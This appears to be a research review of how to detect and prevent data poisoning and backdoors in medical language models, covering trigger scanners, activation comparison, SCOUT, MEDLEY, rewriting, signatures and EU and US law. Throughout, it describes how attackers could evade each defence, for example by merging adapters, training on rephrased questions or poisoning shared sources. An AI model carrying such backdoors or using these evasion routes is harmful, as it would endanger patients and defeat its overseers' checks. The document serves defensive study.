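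Backdoors in general models are just as hard to detect. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 points of that of clean models with the same fine-tuning. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where some scores shifted by up to 10 points. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made a model hostile raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but a hospital with only the suspect model wouldn't know what a clean version would score.

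Asking another model to judge the answers also failed. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy at telling clean from harmful answers was below 1%. Guessing would normally score far higher, so the figure is probably the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 identified. Newer models may be better judges.

A hospital would learn more by asking the model directly about the facts that could do the most harm if it got them wrong, such as the maximum doses of common drugs. But this test would miss errors about any drug it didn't cover, as well as most backdoors.

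### Checking each claim against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers while it is in use. Their screen compares each medical claim with a knowledge graph:

1. Software finds the medical claims in an answer and turns each into a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. "Loperamide treats diarrhoea" becomes (loperamide, treats, diarrhoea).
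2. The software looks for the same triple in the graph.
3. It accepts a claim that has a match and flags one that has none.

The poisoned BioGPT model's claim that mesna treats diarrhoea would become the triple (mesna, treats, diarrhoea). The screen would flag it because a sound knowledge graph has no such link.

The screen needs only the text a model produces, so a hospital could use it even with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. NYU Langone says it works in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware. Staff can also see which claim caused a flag, which makes the result easier to check than a risk score alone.

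However, some harmful advice contains no false triple. If the graph doesn't store doses, a recommendation of 8 grams of paracetamol for pain becomes (paracetamol, treats, pain) and passes. Ibuprofen does treat pain and warfarin does prevent blood clots, so the dangerous combination of the two in the fine-tuning study could also pass unless the screen checks for interactions. The screen would also miss an omitted warning or a consistent preference for one brand of statin. These gaps are inferred from how the screen works, not measured.

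### How many flags would be correct?

In a simulation on text from poisoned models, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Three measures are needed to interpret these figures:

- **Recall (R)** is the share of harmful passages that the screen flags. NYU Langone calls it sensitivity.
- **Precision (P)** is the share of flagged passages that are actually harmful.
- **F1** combines the two, and is high only if both are high: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

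Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

About 80% of the flags in the test were therefore correct, but this precision depends on how common harmful passages are. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 22.6% of the harmless ones to reach 80% precision. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 passages.

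| Harmful passages | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,595 | 1,128 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 919 | 2,031 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 2,234 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 2,255 | 0.4% |

If 1 screened passage in 100 is harmful, staff would have to read about 2,300 flagged passages to find 92 harmful ones, which would take nearly 39 hours at a minute each. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful passages in the test. If only a fifth of the test passages were harmful, the same scores would imply far fewer false alarms, and about 14% of flags would be correct when 1 screened passage in 100 is harmful.

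A hospital could ignore individual flags and watch for a rise in their number. With the error rates in the table, a doubling of harmful passages from 1% to 2% would raise the flagged share only from 23.3% to 24.0%. Chance could easily produce that difference between two samples of 10,000 passages, but probably not between two samples of 100,000. A rise also wouldn't show whether the cause was poisoning or an ordinary fault in a new version.

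New findings also cause false alarms, because a true claim has no match until someone adds it to the graph. Automatic updates from new papers would shorten this delay but would also let attackers add false links. The Scorpius experiment showed that one false abstract can add such a link, and the screen would then accept the false claim. An attacker who knows about the screen could also avoid false links and instead plant text with wrong doses or misleading omissions.

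### What access the other methods need

Other methods examine the model itself, its training data, or its answers to reworded questions, or compare its answers with those of other models. The table shows what each method requires and how close researchers have come to testing it on medical AI.

| Method | What the tester needs | Closest medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring changes in weights | The weights and a clean version for comparison | A large model fine-tuned on advice about hospital patients |
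| Rewording questions | Only the ability to ask the model questions | Two large models with the same patient notes |
| Searching for triggers | The weights | None |
| Comparing internal signals | The weights and a clean model | None |
| Screening tokens with SCOUT | The fine-tuning data | Small diagnosis models and chatbots |
| Comparing several models with MEDLEY | Answers from all the models | None |

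### Larger weights and inconsistent answers

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of poisoning in LoRA adapters for Llama-3.3 70B. They trained adapters on 0%, 50% and 100% harmful answers and compared their L∞, the largest absolute value in a set of weights. L∞ tended to be larger in adapters trained on more harmful answers, probably because moving a model away from its usual answers takes larger adjustments.

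A user with only one adapter can't easily tell whether it is poisoned, because they don't know how large its weights should be. Longer training or an unfamiliar subject might also enlarge the weights. The comparison covered only one model, and at least half of the answers in its poisoned data were harmful. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples might change the weights much less. Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking its adapter weights. At best, this reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, and it helped less with some other tasks.

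An attacker who expects this check could limit how much the weights change during training, though this might make the attack less effective. They could also merge the adapter into the main model before publishing it, leaving no separate adapter to measure. A tester who has the developer's original model could still subtract its weights from those of the published copy. If the copy is supposed to be unchanged, every difference should be zero, and a ROME edit would show up as a change to one matrix. If someone has fine-tuned the whole model for a legitimate purpose, almost all the weights will differ and the edit will be much harder to find.

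Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also expose tampering if the model's advice changes. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the inputs to their poisoned models, the average attack success rate fell by 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 17 on Llama-3.3 70B. The drop may have been larger on GPT-4o because the same model did the rephrasing. An attacker who knows about this check can largely defeat it by including rephrased questions in the poisoned training data. When the researchers did this, rephrasing lowered the success rate on GPT-4o by only about 10 points and raised it on Llama by 1 point.

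### Searches for hidden triggers

If a tester can find a backdoor's trigger, they can demonstrate the harmful behaviour directly. Microsoft (2026) released research on a scanner for open-weight models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. The scanner relies on three signs:

- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input, and its reply becomes much more predictable.
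- **Leaked training examples.** The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and testers can get it to reproduce parts of them.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too, so the tester doesn't have to find the exact wording.

*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that models often leak complete poisoned examples, including the trigger and the intended output. The scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce the three signs. It works without training the model further.

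Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to AI News, it identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

Medical advice has to vary with the patient, but Microsoft says that the scanner has more trouble with varied outputs than with fixed ones and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. An attacker could therefore train a model to give false advice in many forms, or use a trigger without fixed wording, such as the emotional tone in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner's approach assumes a single fixed phrase and doesn't extend to triggers scattered through the input.

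Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each into about 150 test prompts to see which produced the unwanted behaviour most often. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that build up a trigger step by step from the model's calculations never found the planted one, but they produced other strings that also made the model misbehave.

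Real testers would face a harder task than the researchers, who had put the trigger in the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. Testers must also know what behaviour to look for. Each search requires generating about 3.6 million answers. Checking for false doses of 1,000 drugs separately would take 3.6 billion, and trying every pair of tokens for a single drug would take about 86 billion. The search could be shorter if one token of a longer trigger phrase is enough to activate it.

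Some strings that look like triggers were never planted. On one model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking gave no evidence that it had been planted. In two other cases, the planted trigger ranked 23rd and 345th because many other tokens worked as well or better. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of the unplanted strings by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's behaviour and its weights. Planted triggers weakened this link more than ordinary tokens did.

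Their results also suggest that concepts related to a backdoor's trigger can set it off. A backdoor tied to one American president responded to the names of two others in up to 97% of cases. If a backdoor tied to one blood thinner behaved the same way, a tester could find it by asking about another. However, the benchmark also includes an attack with no added trigger word, in which the model becomes negative whenever a particular person is discussed. A false claim about one drug is most like this attack, so searching through random tokens wouldn't help, and the tester would have to ask about the right drug.

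### Comparing internal signals with a clean model

A tester may be able to find a suspicious topic without guessing the trigger or the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the two models' vectors differ most.

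They tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each ranking on how well it put the groups related to the backdoor at the top, with 1 being a perfect score. Across eight backdoored models, one version of the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for the ten highest-ranked groups, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

Detection depended heavily on the type of trigger. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations, while prompts that nearly matched it differed by only 3.7. Another backdoor required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. There the figures were 7.0 and 3.7, so the trigger was much harder to distinguish from near misses.

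The method works only if some of the test prompts are close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A hospital would need a wide range of medical prompts, including questions about rare drugs. It would also need a comparison model that is actually clean, because if both models had learned the same false claim from the web, their vectors might not differ on it.

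Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the leaks that Microsoft's scanner depends on. They trained a backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples, though their own method could strengthen that evidence. The scanner may therefore miss models that leak little.

An attacker who knows about these comparisons could train the model to keep its internal signals close to those of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. When Hughes and colleagues tried something similar on ordinary inputs, backdoors that made replies hostile still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the models with 8 billion weights, which the training ruined. The success rate of backdoors that stopped a model from refusing requests fell from about 39% to 9%. Hughes and colleagues measured whether the backdoors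 survived but didn't test them against a detector. Neither team tried to hide a false medical fact.

### Screening suspicious words with SCOUT

A hospital that does its own fine-tuning can examine the data before it trains the final model. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, train a small temporary model on the suspect data and use it to measure how much each token pushes the model towards the answer an attacker might want. For token t in example x, the influence is

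S = f(x) − f(x without t),

where f is the temporary model's score for that answer. If the score for high blood pressure is 6 with a word and 2 without it, the word's influence is 4. SCOUT averages this over all the examples that contain the word and have that answer. It then removes the examples containing the most influential words, and the hospital trains its real model on the rest.

Afane and colleagues tested two medical attacks with ordinary words as triggers. In one, a common symptom pushed diagnosis models towards diagnosing high blood pressure. In the other, words about eyesight made chatbots recommend a particular clinic. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data. The table shows the average attack success rate for the three diagnosis models and three of the seven chatbots.

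| Model | No defence | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, DistilBERT | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| Diagnosis, RoBERTa-tiny | 68.8% | 28.4% |
| Diagnosis, MobileBERT | 95.8% | 24.6% |
| Chatbot, SmolLM2 135M | 68.4% | 41.2% |
| Chatbot, DialoGPT-small | 100% | 22.9% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 90.3% | 52.3% |

The reductions are large, but a backdoor that still works a quarter or half of the time is dangerous in medicine. SCOUT usually, but not always, did better than the older defences it was compared with. The DistilBERT model's accuracy on ordinary cases rose from 79% to 94%, which is surprising for a method that only removes data. The largest of these chatbots had about a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the models hospitals use now. The extra work added 19% to 32% to the training time.

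SCOUT also can't show whether a dataset is poisoned. It removes the words above a set percentile of influence, so it will remove some words even from clean data. In a diagnosis dataset, these words may include signs of the disease. The tester must also choose which answer to examine, which is much easier with 22 possible diagnoses than with free text.

An attacker could respond by spreading the trigger over many words or by using a writing style as the trigger. In the general tests, a style trigger still worked 42% to 67% of the time after SCOUT was applied. Afane and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence to future research.

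### Watching for disagreement with MEDLEY

Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by comparing several models during everyday use. Their framework, MEDLEY, gives the same case to models from different suppliers, or to older and newer versions of one model, and shows where they disagree instead of merging their answers. Staff record how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes concentrated in one patient group, period or type of decision. If a poisoned model gives a paracetamol dose of 8 grams and three others give 4, a clinician can investigate.

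MEDLEY, which runs several models on every case, needs no access to weights or training data. It could also expose a backdoor that a test before adoption would probably miss, if the trigger appears in a real case. However, Abtahi and colleagues label all their proposed uses of MEDLEY against poisoning as theoretical and unvalidated. They don't know how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false, or what running several models on every case would cost.

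Models also disagree for legitimate reasons. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Suppose a hospital's models normally disagree on 400 of its 10,000 monthly cases, and poisoning adds ten more. Nobody would notice, because the total would often vary by 20 through chance alone. If all ten concerned the paracetamol dose limit, on which the models normally agree, the pattern would be obvious to anyone who checked that topic separately. But monitoring 2,000 topics, each with a 1% monthly chance of a false alarm, would produce about 20 false alarms a month.

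New guidelines can also cause models to disagree, because a newer model may learn them first. Abtahi and colleagues suggest combining models from several suppliers with different versions of each model. If the suppliers' current models agree with each other but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from all the others, that model needs investigation.

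An attacker who knows about MEDLEY could target a source that many developers use, such as Wikipedia, so that several models learn the same false claim and agree on it. They could also introduce a bias gradually, so that staff come to see the resulting disagreement as normal.

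## How can poisoning be prevented, and what do the rules require?

No method reliably detects false medical facts in a finished model, so developers have good reason to keep false text out of the training data. Researchers have measured how well filtering, rewriting and outlier-resistant averaging in federated learning work. Support for most other preventive measures, such as provenance records and limits on who can add data, comes from reasoning and official advice.

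### Choosing sources and recording their origin

A developer can leave out sources that anyone can edit. Training only on guidelines, textbooks and reviewed papers would exclude the web comments that Graf and colleagues studied, but it could still let in some planted claims, since a reviewed journal published a paper that cited bixonimania. Reviewed medical text is far too scarce to pre-train a large general model, so strict selection suits fine-tuning better.

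Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. For a batch of training text, it would list the source, the date, the person who added it, any later changes, and every model version that trained on it. If someone finds the 8-gram paracetamol limit in one batch, the developer can use the record to check everything else from that contributor and identify the affected models, though the record doesn't stop false text from getting in. Abtahi and colleagues recommend provenance tracking as the main defence against a tampered supplier model, and note that hospital archives often lack such records. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm this tracking prevents.

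More evidence supports filters. The public filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most of the planted comments, but the filters didn't check whether claims were true, so a well-written false article would probably pass. Checking each claim against a knowledge graph would have the same gaps as Alber and colleagues' output screen.

A developer could also cap how much text on one topic comes from a single site. In a hypothetical attack that needs 2,000 articles, a cap of 20 per site would force the attacker to use at least 100 sites. However, the cap would also discard good text from specialist sites.

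### Rewriting examples before fine-tuning

A filter either keeps an example or drops it. Rewriting keeps the example but changes its wording, which may remove a trigger or a harmful reply. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a version with three steps:

1. Software searches a collection of safe examples for those most similar to the suspect one.
2. A language model with 8 billion weights receives safety instructions, the safe examples and the suspect example, and writes a new version.
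3. The developer fine-tunes the final model on the new versions only.

They tested it on four general models with 1 to 8 billion weights and five backdoor attacks. Each attack made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The table compares the method with some of the alternatives they tried.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Changing the training procedure (CROW) | 68.6% |
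| Replacing suspicious tokens as the model writes (CleanGen) | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without safe examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% |

The abstract gives relative reductions of 51% compared with earlier backdoor defences and 25.7% compared with other rewriting methods. In the table, adding safe examples lowers the success rate by only 9.5 percentage points. The results also varied by model, from 16.5% on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 44.6% on Llama-3.1 8B. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, safe examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't quantify the increase.

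The method adds fairly little time. In a small test, rewriting the data, training the model and running it took 6.5 minutes in total, compared with 4.7 minutes without a defence and 33.7 with CleanGen. Models fine-tuned on a rewritten set of ordinary instructions also did at least as well, on average, on seven general benchmarks as models fine-tuned on the original set. But those benchmarks would barely reflect errors such as a lost date or an altered dose in a clinical note.

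Rewriting also helped against poison with no trigger. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. Llama-3.1 8B then complied with 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1% before fine-tuning. Rewriting with safe examples reduced this to 33.4%, still about 16 times the original rate.

A false medical fact would probably be harder to remove. A rewriting model can recognise a request for help with a crime, but a false dose looks like any other dose. In Graf and colleagues' test, most false claims survived rewriting. The rewriting model might correct the dose if the safe collection contained a paracetamol guideline, and Halloran and Bhatt suggest specialised collections as future work. The developer would also have to protect that collection from tampering and check that the model doesn't "correct" unusual doses that are right for a particular patient.

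### Who may add data or feedback

Passwords and firewalls keep outsiders away from fine-tuning data but don't stop insiders. A hospital could require a second person to approve each batch and limit how many examples one person can contribute. In federated learning, outlier-resistant averaging limits a dishonest hospital's influence, but it works less well when only a few hospitals take part.

A developer could protect feedback by having three reviewers judge each pair of answers and using the majority's choice. A dishonest reviewer would then decide the result only when the other two disagree. If honest reviewers disagree on 20% of pairs, the dishonest one controls 20% of the results instead of all. However, honest reviewers probably disagree most often where several drugs are acceptable, which is also where a commercial bias is easiest to hide.

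A hospital that develops its own model is still exposed to poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues point out that its own staff can poison the data just as easily, and that a hospital usually has fewer security specialists than a large supplier. It also tends to start from someone else's pre-trained model. They recommend regular staff training, including exercises in which a security team simulates a data-poisoning attack. Nobody appears to have tested this advice, the approval rules or the contribution limits against a real or simulated attack on a medical language model.

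### Retraining in stages

Each retraining gives false data another chance to enter. A cautious developer would train a candidate model, ask it and the current version the same questions, and investigate any important medical answer that changed. It would then release the candidate to a few clinics before the rest. These steps could reveal a false dose that the model gives to every user, but probably not a backdoor.

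The developer should also keep earlier versions of the model, with their training data, so that it can go back to a clean one. This is safer than trying to remove the poison with more training, which edits and backdoors can survive.

The previous version may also be poisoned. If a developer releases a new version every three months and discovers an attack a year after the first poisoned release, it may have released five poisoned versions by then. It would need to have kept at least its last six versions to have a clean one. One year is the upper end of Abtahi and colleagues' usual estimate of detection time.

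### What a hash and a signature can prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. A toy version could multiply each weight by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The weights 12, 40 and 7 give 12 + 80 + 21 = 113, so the hash is 16. If an attacker changes 40 to 41, the sum is 115 and the hash is 18, which reveals the change.

An attacker could easily defeat this toy function by using the weights 14, 39 and 7, which also give a hash of 113. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Changing a single weight in a model would therefore change its hash.

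A hash alone offers little protection if it appears on the same web page as the model, because an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. A hospital calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

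| What happened | Does the signature check pass? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights after signing | No |
| An impostor signed an altered copy with their own key | Only if the hospital uses the impostor's public key |
| Someone stole the developer's private key and signed an altered copy | Yes |
| The developer trained on poisoned data and then signed the model | Yes |

In the last case, the signature correctly shows that the weights are the ones the developer signed. The hash function processes only the numbers in the weights, not the text the model writes, so it works the same way whether the model gives 4 grams or 8. A signature also covers only the signed files. A hospital that adds an unsigned LoRA adapter or converts the weights to another format is no longer running exactly what the developer signed.

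Hashes can protect datasets in the same way. If a dataset consists of web addresses, its compiler can publish a hash of each page's content so that users can check whether the page has changed. If someone bought an expired domain and replaced a page, the new page would fail the check, but so would a legitimate page whose owner had corrected a typo. The check would also miss false information that was already on a page when the compiler hashed it.

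### What a hospital that buys a model can do

A hospital that buys an AI scribe usually can't inspect the training data, so it depends on the supplier's answers to questions such as these:

- Which base model does the product use, and did the supplier verify its signature?
- Who can add fine-tuning data or feedback, and do customers' notes enter the training set?
- Can the hospital test an update before using it, and return to the previous version?
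- What tests for poisoning has the supplier run, and how soon would it report suspected tampering?

The hospital should put the supplier's important answers in the contract. Even an honest supplier may know little about the pre-training data of a model it bought from another company.

The hospital can also test the product itself. It might ask direct questions about doses, and also play a scripted consultation to an AI scribe and compare the draft with the script. Repeating a question makes an error more likely to appear. If a model gives a false dose in 10% of its answers, asking once has a 10% chance of finding the error, while asking 30 times has a 96% chance, assuming the answers are independent. The hospital should repeat the tests after every update and keep the questions private.

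A fixed limit outside the model can stop some harm even if nobody detects the poisoning. For example, prescribing software could block any order for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, whatever the AI recommends. Abtahi and colleagues favour building such constraints into medical AI. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would stand out. Harmful advice within the limits would still get through.

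While the model is in use, the hospital should log how clinicians edit its drafts. When someone reports a suspicious answer, the hospital needs to save the input, the output, the model version and any documents the system retrieved. Otherwise nobody may be able to recover what the model wrote, as in the sodium bromide case. In the United States, hospitals must notify the regulator and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, but this duty doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device.

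When a hospital withdraws a product, it has to give staff another way to write notes, and find and correct the notes that the affected version drafted. It can find them only if each note records which version drafted it. Until someone has checked those notes, the hospital should also keep them out of summaries and training data. These precautions are sensible, but nobody appears to have tested how well they work against a poisoned medical model.

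### European law

The table lists the main rules and advice, including those discussed in the next part.

| Rule or advice | Binding? | Does it cover note-drafting tools? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the tool counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | Yes, since August 2025 | Only the underlying model |
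| US law on the cybersecurity of connected medical devices | Yes | Only if the tool counts as a device |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices and their cybersecurity | No | Only if the tool counts as a device |
| Security agencies' advice on AI training data | No | Yes |
| US hospital guidance on responsible AI | No | Yes |

Article 15 is the only binding rule in the table that mentions data poisoning. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. The same applies to attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. This would cover a supplier that unknowingly builds its product on an edited open-weight model.

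Article 15 doesn't specify a test or an acceptable attack success rate. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right that the Act lacks a specific requirement for adversarial testing, although it addresses poisoning directly. Under the article, backup plans may also help make a system robust. Developers of systems that keep learning, such as a scribe that trains on its own notes, must limit feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input.

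These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including pricing health insurance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. EU device law already requires manufacturers to manage information security risks.

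The August 2028 date applies to AI devices that need an outside assessment. The exact duties may still change, because the Commission can limit parts of the AI Act where device law offers equal protection. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for those decisions. A separate article in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a proposal to put some medical software in a lower risk class. If the lower class removed the need for an outside assessment, the software would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The same proposal would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents.

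A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product, but the European Union has now clarified that this term excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments, however, may itself be a medical device. The classification therefore depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose, even though a false dose in a plain note can also harm a patient.

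Developers of the general-purpose models these products are built on already have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. This gives buyers some information about where the training data came from, but a summary won't reveal 250 poisoned documents.

Manufacturers also lack agreed technical standards, which would give them a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Abtahi and colleagues see an earlier opportunity in the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data across borders. They want its detailed rules, which the Commission must adopt by March 2027, to require adversarial testing and outlier-resistant averaging.

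Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an attack takes 6 to 12 months to detect, a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period may already have deleted the evidence.

### United States law and voluntary advice

US law requires manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The list may identify the code that runs a model without showing what the model learned. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet these requirements, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning as a threat. Neither document is binding, but a manufacturer that ignores FDA guidance may find it harder to get a device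 approved.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA focuses on gradual declines in performance rather than deliberate attacks. The FDA documents they cite date from 2017 to 2023, so their criticism doesn't cover the 2025 draft. But their main complaint, that nobody has to test a device's resistance to poisoning before selling it, still seems fair.

Most US note-drafting tools probably fall outside these rules. Congress excluded administrative software and some record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device, as long as it isn't meant to analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. England's health service is stricter. In its 2025 guidance on scribes, it considers software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely to be a medical device.

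The most relevant technical advice is voluntary. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand advised AI developers to use trusted sources, track provenance, and protect data with hashes and digital signatures. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals monitor their AI tools and report safety problems confidentially. Their guidance covers responsible use in general, so a hospital could follow it without testing for poisoning.

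### Do privacy laws get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law could protect an attacker who sends false patients with scripted histories to a health system. Each visit looks genuine on its own, so a hospital has to compare many patients' records to see the pattern. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both restrict the use of those records. The hospital may therefore need evidence of an attack to justify the only search that could provide it. Many hospitals also avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

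Yet the same paper acknowledges that both laws permit such work under certain conditions, and calls the obstacles operational rather than insurmountable. The legal texts support this. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for "health care operations", which include auditing and fraud detection, without asking each patient. The ethics approval that Abtahi and colleagues mention is required for some research, but not for ordinary operations. HIPAA's security rule even requires hospitals to protect the integrity of electronic records.

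Searching across several hospitals is harder. HIPAA generally lets one hospital share identifiable records for another's fraud detection only if both have treated the patient. If each false patient visits a different hospital, no hospital can easily see the whole pattern. The hospitals could compare records without names or other identifying details, but this might remove the clues that link the visits.

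To process health data under the GDPR, a hospital needs both a general legal basis and a specific exception for health data. Abtahi and colleagues suggest "legitimate interests" as the general basis, but public authorities can't rely on it for their official tasks, so many public hospitals would need another. The exception they cite, for public health, requires a basis in EU or national law. A search may therefore be lawful in some countries but not in others.

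The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. This restriction would matter if software refused appointments to patients it had flagged as suspicious. It would matter much less if a person reviewed the flagged notes and the hospital only left them out of a training set, because the patients' care wouldn't change.

Leaving flagged notes out of the training data is also more practical than turning patients away. Suppose a health system has a million genuine visits and 500 false ones, and its search catches every false visit but also flags one genuine visit in 1,000. Two thirds of the 1,500 flagged visits would be genuine, and turning those patients away could be dangerous and discriminatory. Even removing their notes needs care, because if most of these patients belong to one demographic group, the model will learn less about that group.

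The 2026 changes to the AI Act may make it easier in Europe to look for the effects of such an attack. They give more developers and users of AI a legal basis for processing sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use it to check whether a model misses heart disease more often in one group of patients, but it doesn't clearly cover a search for the false patient records themselves.
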